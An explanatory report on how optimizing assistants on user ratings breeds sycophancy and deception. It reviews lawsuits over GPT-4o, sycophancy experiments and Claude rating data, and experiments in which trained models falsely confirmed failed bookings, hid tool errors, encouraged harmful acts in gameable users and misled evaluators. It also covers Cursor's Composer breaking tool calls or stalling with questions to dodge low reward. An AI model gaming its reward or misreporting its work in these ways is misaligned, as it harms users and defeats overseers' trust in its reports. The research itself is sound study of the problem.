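In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By June 2026 OpenAI was facing at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, and Florida had become the first US state to sue it. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) covers the case of Michael Lines, who alleges that GPT-4o fed a manic episode in 2025 to keep him engaged. OpenAI has responded to such claims in general by saying that it trains its models to direct people towards help if they express an intent to harm themselves.

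Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. These are allegations, and they reach well beyond the April update, which was in full service for only a few days. OpenAI says it failed to measure flattery, while the states allege that it wanted the effects. Internal records of why OpenAI chose HH could help decide between these explanations, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways they might become public.

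OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That would be about 800,000 people if the share refers to the roughly 800 million who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025. A few days later, the company also shut down "chatgpt-4o-latest", a chat version it had offered to outside developers, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

As of 18 November 2026, developers can still use the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o in their own software. These predate the March and April 2025 updates. OpenAI plans to shut down both versions on 14 January 2027.

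## Do users reward answers that harm them?

Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering GPT-4o update, but it differed from the older version in several ways, so they may have liked it for reasons other than flattery. Researchers have since tested more directly whether users reward answers that harm them. Some gave people advice that either took their side or did not, and others compared users' ratings of real conversations with signs of harm in those conversations.

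The first evidence came from the comparisons that developers use for RLHF. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and the preference models trained to imitate them sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic response over a correct one. But Shapira and colleagues later found that reward models favoured agreement on only 30–40% of factual questions. Later work has also extended the finding from agreement with users' claims to approval of their actions.

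### Experiments with advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 widely used models approve of users' behaviour (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which readers had voted that the writer was at fault. The models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of the posts and of the harmful acts in 47% of cases. On the requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher.

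The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because 48, 51 and 47 average about 49, and a ratio to the Reddit voters' approval rate of zero is undefined. The zero baseline is also harsh, since any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the voters would look sycophantic. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the method in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to Science in July 2026. In a reply under the same title, Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. Still, honest disagreement with the voters is unlikely to explain why the models sided with the writer in half the disputes.

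They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit voters. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic version approved of users' behaviour about as often as commercial models do. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the others.

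| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Willingness to repair covers apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour, so the 10% fall does not measure apologies alone. The experiments measured what people intended just after reading the advice, not whether they later apologized. In the live chats, nobody knew who was at fault, so some of the participants who became surer they were in the right may have been correct. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, but participants had less at stake.

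Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version that covers two of the three experiments, reports that people rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher in both. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so they could not compare the two and knowingly choose the flattering one. The result is therefore a good guide to thumbs ratings, because users who click a thumb usually haven't seen an alternative reply either.

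A 9% difference is small, but training can amplify it. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Suppose a model takes the user's side in half of its replies, and a developer uses these scores as the reward in the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues studied. The model would then take the user's side in 61% of replies at an optimization strength of 1, and in 80% at a strength of 3. The starting share and the strengths are invented, and real training also uses other signals.

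Sycophantic advice changed how right participants felt and how willing they were to make amends. The effect did not differ significantly between warm and neutral, machine-like language, or between advice participants thought came from an AI and advice they thought came from a person. A company could therefore make its assistant sound less warm, or label its replies more clearly as AI-generated, without making its advice any less harmful.

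### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

In the experiments, the researchers decided in advance whether the AI would take the participant's side. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, who also led the 2023 study, and three colleagues looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They could not see what happened to the users afterwards, so they mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions. They distinguished three kinds:

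- Reality distortion potential, where Claude could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that intelligence services are watching them. Severe cases made up about 1 in 1,300 conversations.
- Value judgment distortion potential, where the user hands moral judgments over to Claude, for example by asking it to decide whether a partner is a bad person. Severe cases made up about 1 in 2,100.
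- Action distortion potential, where the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a message to a former partner exactly as Claude wrote it. Severe cases made up about 1 in 6,000.

A smaller Claude model first removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as technical work, and a larger one graded the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, although that is a fairly easy test on a four-level scale.

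The evidence on ratings comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the sample as a whole. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment potential and in every subject area.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had already happened. The share of thumbs-ups was still above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, but well below the baseline when they had acted on Claude's scripts or moral judgments against their own values. Anthropic describes people who sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition. People who had come to believe in conspiracies wrote things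 like "you've opened my eyes". Some of them had ended relationships or lost money because of those beliefs, and most expressed no regret.

The likely reason is that some harms are easier to notice than others. Someone who sends a clumsy message to a former partner may learn within the hour, from the reply or the lack of one, that it was a mistake. Someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on them doesn't get that kind of correction, because new coincidences look like more proof. In the complaint formula, p is high for the first kind of error and close to zero for the second.

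However, the contrast comes partly from the method. The researchers often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, and a person who has just written that Claude made them do something stupid is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Similarly, they identified false beliefs partly by the user's enthusiastic agreement. Someone who sent a damaging message and never returned to the chat would not appear in either group. The results therefore show that users give harmful answers lower ratings once they recognize the harm, but not how often they recognize it.

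Asking for a rating after the user has seen how the advice turned out, known as *hindsight feedback*, would probably catch many of the regretted messages, but it would catch few of the false beliefs, because the users who held them still approved of Claude after acting on what it had told them.

A company that looks only at average ratings would probably miss both problems. About 1 in 200 conversations had moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Suppose a new version doubles that to 1 in 100, and users give such conversations a thumbs-up 10 percentage points more often than others. The overall share of thumbs-ups would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, too little for most A/B tests to detect. But if the company trains on individual ratings, each thumbs-up on such a conversation rewards the model for confirming a delusion. Some real users do reward such answers, as Williams and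 colleagues assumed in their simulations.

### Testing a preference model for the same bias

Training on a preference model instead of raw ratings can change which replies earn a reward. Sharma and his colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, collected 32 replies from Claude to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets.

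Stronger selection by the preference model hardly changed the share of disempowering replies. The researchers compared it with one selector that picked a disempowering reply whenever it could and another that always avoided them, and its results were far from both. The preference model did not have the clear bias that the raw user ratings suggest, but it did not correct the problem either.

The paper's examples also show that a disempowering reply is not necessarily an error in this report's sense. In one, a user with a deadline has not eaten by one in the afternoon and asks the assistant to just decide what to do. The preference model gave 0.84 to a reply that ordered the user to stop and eat, and −0.14 to one that gave much the same advice but ended by asking which option seemed more doable. Many tired people would also prefer the first reply. The AI grader that labelled the replies was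 also noisy, and sometimes labelled replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best".

The false beliefs are therefore the strongest evidence that users reward errors. A high rating for a ready-made script is much weaker evidence, because the script may have been what the user needed.

### How much complaints tell a developer

Other research suggests that complaints often do point to bad answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied what users typed after an answer in two large public collections of chats. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Refusals don't seem to explain the complaints, because they made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere. Most of the displeasure was about poor answers,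 so probably few complaints in these chats were about justified refusals.

Praise was less reliable. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users thanked models for answering requests the models should have refused. But in the collection closer to everyday use, praised answers also followed the best-written requests. These findings are rough because the researchers used a language model to find the feedback, and it matched human labels only 55% of the time when sorting messages into positive, negative and neither.

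Liu and colleagues then trained two small models to favour praised answers and avoid criticized ones. One improved, though in some tests only slightly. The other barely changed on a test of short questions and got worse on a harder test of longer requests. They also had a stronger model rewrite the criticized answers in light of the user's objection, and trained the small models on the rewrites. This mostly gave better results on the short questions than training on answers the stronger model wrote from scratch, but worse results on the harder test.

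In a later study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such results understate the value of feedback because the AI judges that score them are poor at recognizing a successful correction. They took 500 good answers, damaged each in four ways, for example by reversing cause and effect, and asked models to repair the damaged answers with and without a simulated user's complaint. They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints.

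| Share of problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged answers, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Damaged answers, small model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

Among real complaints where only the informed repair fixed the problem, an AI judge chose that repair 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Users therefore seem to know things that an automated check misses, and a company that ignored their complaints would lose that knowledge.

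The results for real complaints need more caution than those for the damaged answers. Human reviewers agreed only weakly with the AI's verdicts on whether a real problem had been fixed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The verdicts also measured whether a new answer addressed the complaint, so a model that abandoned a correct answer because a user objected could count as having fixed the problem. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping only complaints that should apply to every user who asks the same question, which were 48% of the total. Many of the others were personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe.

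Both studies also used written complaints, which can describe the problem, while a thumbs-down without a comment indicates only that something was wrong. Neither study could measure the errors that users failed to notice, which are the main concern with Claude's ratings.

Users who rate answers are not a random sample, so their ratings are a weak guide to users in general. This matters less for predicting what a model would learn, because a company that trains on thumbs ratings uses only the ratings of people who click.

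The mix of conversations that users rate can also change over time. In Claude's rated conversations, signs of disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, but one possible explanation they give is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users click thumbs-down on fewer of them and personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. If that is right, thumbs ratings become a riskier training signal as a product improves, because the basic mistakes they measure best are the first to disappear from the ratings.

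### Users who want reassurance

Some people may knowingly want an assistant that comforts them or makes their decisions. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts and scripts, with questions such as "what should I do", and seldom pushed back. An adult who asks for help with a difficult message and is glad to get it has not necessarily been harmed, and a company that refused to help would be imposing its own idea of independence.

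The experiments on advice suggest that many people do not realize when they are being reassured. According to Stanford's 2026 account of the study, participants apparently could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable, partly because the models rarely told users directly that they were right. When one user said he had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. In the second experiment, sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. People who knowingly wanted comfort would have had little reason to think the adviser was objective.

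When someone asks for comfort and gets it, a high rating is a fair sign that the assistant did its job. The rating is much weaker evidence of that when the user asked whether they were in the wrong and mistook comfort for an impartial answer.

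## Models that learn to hide failures from users

The ratings of Claude conversations show that some users favourably rate answers that harm them. That study didn't train a model on the ratings, so it can't show what a model would learn from them. The failed flight booking comes from an experiment by Williams and colleagues that did train a model on ratings. They compared the model's behaviour before and after training, then tried two ways to stop it from learning to hide its failures.

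### How the training worked

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another copy of it played most of the users. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played them in one setting where Llama was not realistic enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that training never used the same one twice.

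Training ran in rounds:

1. The current model talks to a batch of simulated users, in most runs 160 for each environment.
2. The model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is an average of the ratings it might give, weighted by how likely it is to give each one.
3. The researchers rank the conversations by score. They label the top sixteenth thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and discard the rest.
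4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) updates the model from these labels.
5. The updated model talks to a new batch of users.

Real users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, and the simulated users were very bad at imitating this, so the researchers used rankings instead. They stopped training when the ratings levelled off and kept the version with the highest ratings, as a company probably would. The basic procedure did not check whether replies were true.

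KTO can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces occasionally by chance, and Llama behaved well at the start, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. Williams and colleagues were therefore surprised that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme.

They built four settings, which they divided into 28 sub-settings.

| Setting | Sub-settings | What the user wants | What the model learned to do |
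|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12, including gambling, smoking and theft | Support for a harmful desire | Encourage the desire |
| Booking assistance | 4: events, flights, hotels and restaurants | A booking, which the tool fails to make | Hide the failure |
| Action advice | 8, including drinking and skipping medication | Advice on whether to take a risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | 4: liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right | The assistant's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

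In one action-advice conversation, a transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of an anti-rejection drug. The trained model replies that one missed dose probably won't make a huge difference. The simulated patient skips it, feels wonderful and gives the assistant a high rating. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, because the harmful action always leads to a good experience.

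### What the booking assistant learned

The researchers scripted the start of each booking conversation. The customer asks for a ticket, a room or a table, the assistant collects the details and calls the booking tool, and the tool returns an error that the customer cannot see. The model being trained writes what comes next.

In one conversation, a customer wanted a weekend pass for a film festival. Before training on ratings, the model said there was a slight technical issue and it would try again. After training, it claimed to have retrieved the festival's details, invented the dates and a $50 price, and offered to book the pass. In another conversation, a couple wanted a table at a rooftop restaurant for their anniversary, and the trained model confirmed a reservation it never made.

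Customers tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned a failure. These false reports avoid such ratings, as do the nudges away from booking and the evasions described earlier. As a result, errors and ratings both rose during training.

In the restaurant example from the conference version of Williams and colleagues' paper, the tool's message ended with an instruction not to provide false information after an error, but the model did so anyway. If a company trains on ratings and relies on a line in the system prompt to keep the assistant honest, the training could make that line ineffective.

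The tool failed in every conversation, so the model could never earn a good rating by making the booking. The experiment therefore shows what training favours when success is impossible and honesty lowers ratings, but not how often a model whose tool usually works would learn to hide an occasional failure rather than try again.

Lying also spread to conversations where it had not been rewarded. A model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tested it on them. A company that excluded bookings from its ratings data, because customers can't see the tool, might still get an assistant that falsely confirms bookings.

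When the booking model could reason in a private scratchpad before replying, it stopped inventing details but still hid the error by not mentioning it. Checking these replies for false statements would turn up fewer problems, although the customer would be no better informed.

### Targeting a small minority of users

In therapy-style conversations, many real people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the simulated users *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies can win their approval. These runs produced the earlier finding that a model can single out gameable users even when they are only 2% of all users.

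An invented example shows why training would favour encouraging only gameable users. Suppose most users rate an honest reply 7 and an encouraging one 2, while gameable users rate the honest reply 3 and the encouraging one 9. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that is always honest averages 6.92, and one that encourages everyone averages 2.14. A model that encourages only the gameable users averages 7.04, the highest of the three. That is only 0.12 points above the honest model, a gain that a company watching its average rating could easily overlook.

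The ranking step gives the minority more weight. Two per cent of 160 conversations is about three, but if a company ranks all its users together and those three get the highest ratings, they make up three of the ten thumbs-up examples that the model trains on.

This works only if the model can tell users apart. With the same invented ratings, a model that could not would gain by encouraging everyone only if more than 45% of users were gameable. Williams and colleagues gave the model a profile of each user, like the notes an assistant with a memory feature might keep. The profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

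They later removed or disguised these hints, in runs where half of the users were gameable. When the profiles differed only in whether a user liked red or blue, the model learned to exploit the difference even faster. They suspect the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. When conversations opened identically, so that only a user's later messages could reveal whether they were gameable, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the rest.

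These follow-ups show that a model can pick up arbitrary or subtle signs of who will reward it. They do not show that it could find a 2% minority from subtle signs alone, because encouraging the wrong person reduces the reward much less when half of the users like being encouraged. The 2% result is most relevant to products that store a lot of information about each user.

### Why standard tests missed the change

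Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on their trained models. The first uses 1,070 quiz questions to measure how far the model's accuracy shifts when the user states an opinion about the answer. The second measures how much the model's feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution shifts when the user says, for example, that they like it or wrote it. The third has the model complete each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times and estimates the chance that at least one of the 25 completions is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three.

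| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

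The booking model, which had learned to lie to customers, scored the same as the model that had not. The tests measure agreement and offensive language, and a cheerful false booking confirmation contains neither. The action-advice model scored better than the original on all three tests.

Training on political questions raised the score for sycophantic answers, as expected of a model that had learned to agree with everybody. Training on therapy talk also raised two of the scores when all the users were gameable, but not when only 2% were. General tests rarely include the kind of user who triggers the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Attackers usually plant backdoors deliberately, but this behaviour came from ordinary optimization.

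They recommend inspecting conversations like those the model trained on. Only the company that trained the model can easily do this, because outsiders do not have those conversations. Even then, the AI judge in their experiments was much better at recognizing open encouragement of drug use than a gentle push away from a booking.

### Two attempts to prevent it

The first safeguard was to continue safety training while the model learned from ratings, using examples from two public safety datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations barely decreased.

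Worse, this safeguard improved the test scores. The model in the last row of the table still encouraged gameable users' harmful desires, yet it has the best or nearly the best score in every column. A company that compared only the scores would conclude that its safety training had worked.

The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before they reached the training set, whatever rating the user had given. One version followed a generic prompt, and another followed a list of written principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and vetoed anything above 2. A fourth used the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples.

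The filter often reduced harmful behaviour, though no version was clearly the best. In booking assistance, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead. When the film festival customer wondered whether reading subtitles for several films would be tiring, the model trained with the filter agreed that it might be and suggested trying a shorter film before committing to a whole weekend, without mentioning that the tool had failed.

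GPT-4o-mini had the information it needed to catch this. Its input included the tool's error, and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. But each sentence in the reply could pass as considerate advice, and the reply deceived by omission. Checking that the customer either had a booking at the end or knew there was none would have caught both the lies and the nudges.

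The filter failed differently in therapy conversations and political questions. It worked as intended, in that the conversations it let through were much less harmful than the model's usual output. But the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline replies that the filter had rated acceptable.

One objection to the argument that optimizing on complaints hides errors is that other signals will catch what users miss. These results weaken that objection. A second signal, the filter, did catch the open lies, but training then produced behaviour that satisfied users and passed the filter while still leaving customers without a booking or an explanation. The filter used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and a more capable judge might have noticed the omission.

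### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Language models played every user in that experiment. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues instead studied people, though these were paid evaluators rather than customers. The researchers trained small models on two tasks and measured how well people could judge the models' answers before and after training.

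In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and 10 computing students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

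For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on the general preferences of users of a chatbot comparison site. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests of each puzzle, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
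|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate in any of the three cases. In the first row, evaluators' accuracy fell from slightly above chance to below it. The evaluators had not become careless, since on the programming task they spent more time on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

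The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. In the reading task, the models made up plausible statistics or quotations and argued consistently for one answer, where the original model sometimes contradicted itself. In programming, they wrote dense code without helper functions, so evaluators could not follow the logic and had to rely on a few tests of their own. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the original model's attempt at the same puzzle passed 58.3%. Evaluators were more likely to notice that the original model's program was wrong, because it was easy to read and often failed the first test they tried.

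In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actually being correct. It became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the deception.

### The dispute over the reading results

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later found serious faults in the reading experiment's code. Training had cut the passages down to their first few hundred tokens. According to a check by GPT-4o, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, with none of the passage.

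A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly, and a reward model that has never seen the passage can't reward correct answers, so the model can learn only to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer version of Llama, and had it reason before answering. The trained model's accuracy now rose along with its reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

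When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model did not learn to answer correctly, but something else, perhaps the older model or the way it was prompted, seems to have contributed to the original decline in accuracy. They nevertheless attribute all of the reward hacking to the missing text.

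Wen and colleagues defended the restricted information as part of the design, because real evaluators often cannot check a long source either. Their first author pointed to earlier work in which human judges had no access to the full story. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help, and that the paper mentions neither restriction. They are right about the omission. Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as standard practice, and readers had no way to know that the model was mostly guessing.

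The criticism also has limitations, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators and corrected only one of the three experiments. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where training cut off roughly a third of the puzzles and limited answers to 384 tokens. The token limit may have pushed the model towards the dense code that evaluators found hard to read, but nobody has rerun that experiment without it.

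The evaluators in the original study accepted more wrong answers after the training, so a model can learn to fool people who are trying to catch it. The study is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The corrected run suggests that a model will learn to answer correctly if it is able to and if whoever scores it can check the answers. Many customer-service conversations meet neither condition. For example, when a booking tool is down and the customer can't see its error message, the assistant is in much the same position as a model answering questions about a passage it has not read.

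Micah Carroll, one of the critics, was also one of the two lead researchers on the earlier experiment with simulated bookings. That paper had cited Wen and colleagues' results as supporting evidence from real people, and his later criticism removes part of that support. The criticism does not affect the simulated results. Chandna and colleagues also stress that customers' ratings differ in important ways from those of paid evaluators.

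### Limits of the simulations and the reply to them

The experiment with simulated users has three limitations. The models were small, the users were language models rather than people, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected users to reward bad behaviour.

When the training was repeated with Google's Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, harmful behaviour emerged in all three. The largest is far smaller than the models behind the leading commercial assistants. More capable models might be better at fixing failures, which would leave fewer to hide, but they might also be better at hiding them.

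*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports a related experiment, also using KTO and simulated feedback, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer model of similar size. When nearly 40% of the users were biased, the model became substantially less honest on tests of deception. In the therapy experiment, only 2% of users were gameable, but that was enough for the model to learn a different failure, mistreating those users. A company with far fewer biased users than 40% could therefore have a model that passes tests of general honesty but still mistreats a small group of users.

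Williams and colleagues defend their use of simulated users by saying they wanted to show which behaviors can emerge, not how often they do. Training on real people would have been expensive and, in settings such as drug use, unethical. They also argue that simulated users need not represent most people, because a model can learn to find even a small fraction of real users who reward harmful replies.

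The reply is strong for therapy talk, given how some real Claude users rated responses that confirmed their delusions. But it applies only if the model has information that sets those users apart. Paid evaluators are harder to target this way because the model normally has no information about them, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general.

In booking assistance, every customer is gameable, not just a minority, because even a sceptical, well-informed customer cannot see the tool's error message. The deception works only until the missing booking comes to light, and Williams and colleagues note that customers would probably discover the lie eventually.

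The objection about chosen settings is the hardest to answer. In the basic experiment, ratings were the only reward, the booking tool never worked, and the simulated customers disliked honest admissions. Companies, however, combine ratings with other signals, and most real bookings succeed. The results show that training on ratings can quickly produce concealment that nobody intended, but they can't be used to estimate how often a commercial assistant would learn it.

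As recently as October 2026, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* cited both studies among the evidence that optimizing for feedback can lead to manipulation or dishonesty. Its citation of the reading experiment now needs a qualification.

### When a deployed assistant reports a false success

Suppose a deployed assistant tells a customer that a refund went through when it actually failed, and the customer notices. The conversation and the payment record together prove that the report was false, but they don't show what caused it.

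Training on user ratings is only one possible cause of a false refund claim. Language models made things up long before companies trained them on user ratings, and a model may have guessed that the refund succeeded because refunds usually do. The payment tool may have returned an ambiguous message. The system prompt may tell the assistant to stay positive, or the model may have learned the habit from paid raters who, like users, could not see the tool's output. In tracing the source of made-up claims, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* distinguishes deception from hallucination, where a model produces a falsehood without any sign that it has the right information. A false refund claim could also be either.

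The cause is clear in the booking experiment because Williams and colleagues showed the model the same conversation before and after training. To establish the cause in a commercial product, researchers would need to compare two versions that differ only in whether they were trained on the ratings signal. Usually only the company could make that comparison.

Chandna and colleagues state that optimizing for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people, but they offer this as a caveat to their criticism, not as their own finding. The flattering GPT-4o update is only a partial example, because its fault was excessive praise and the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data on it is unknown.

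Williams and colleagues also examine chatbots that encouraged people to do serious harm. The best-known cases by 2024, including those of a man who wanted to kill the Queen and another who died by suicide, happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. Chai Research ran one of these platforms and had described training its chatbots to keep users engaged. Screenshots from the Chai case show replies that resemble those of the trained therapy models, and Williams and colleagues think the engagement training could have produced them.

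That is a reason for suspicion, and they claim no more. Companion apps attract lonely and distressed people, so such cases could be concentrated there even if the ratings had no effect on the models. The published cases also involve encouragement rather than false reports of completed work. A customer can disprove such a report with a bank statement, and these reports seldom make the news.

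## When the absence of a complaint is scored as success

Most users give no feedback. At Google, developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of their turns with a coding assistant. A company that turns reactions into a score therefore has to decide how to count silence, and that decision can affect the score more than the reactions do. Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations end with a thumbs-up, 5 with a thumbs-down and 85 with nothing. If the company ignores the silent conversations, its success rate is 67%. If it counts silence as success, the rate is 95%, and if it counts silence as failure, the rate is 10%.

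Any of these rules might be good enough for spotting a sudden change. But once the company tunes the system to raise the score, the system can score higher by turning complaints into silence. If one of the five thumbs-downs becomes no rating at all, the score rises from 67% to 71% under the first rule and from 95% to 96% under the second, whether the user got a better answer or gave up. Counting silence as failure removes this incentive, but it penalizes quick, correct answers that people accept without comment, and it would reward an assistant for pestering users for a thumbs-up.

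### How Composer learned to avoid bad scores

Cursor's coding model, Composer, uses *tool calls* to read files, run commands and change code. A tool call is a structured message that the surrounding software carries out. If the message is malformed, the software can't carry it out.

Cursor retrains Composer on customers' reactions as often as every five hours, so the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. Jackson and colleagues write that training on an older version's sessions would increase the risk of over-optimizing.

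Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

The second failure was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it never wrote could not lower its score. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor could not penalize every question, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. After monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, Cursor changed the reward to stabilize the behaviour.

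The table uses invented numbers to show why both habits led to higher reward. An edit scores 1 if the user accepts it and −1 if the user rejects it. Cursor has not published its revised reward, so the last row shows only one possible repair. In that row, asking a question subtracts 0.1, and the model also receives the reward for the edit it makes after the user answers.

| Composer's choice | Easy task (90% chance of success) | Hard task (30%) | Ambiguous task (30%, or 80% after a question) |
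|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt the edit | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Break the call, and Cursor discards the example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the call, and Cursor counts a failure | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ask, with no score for unwritten code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, with a score for the later edit | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

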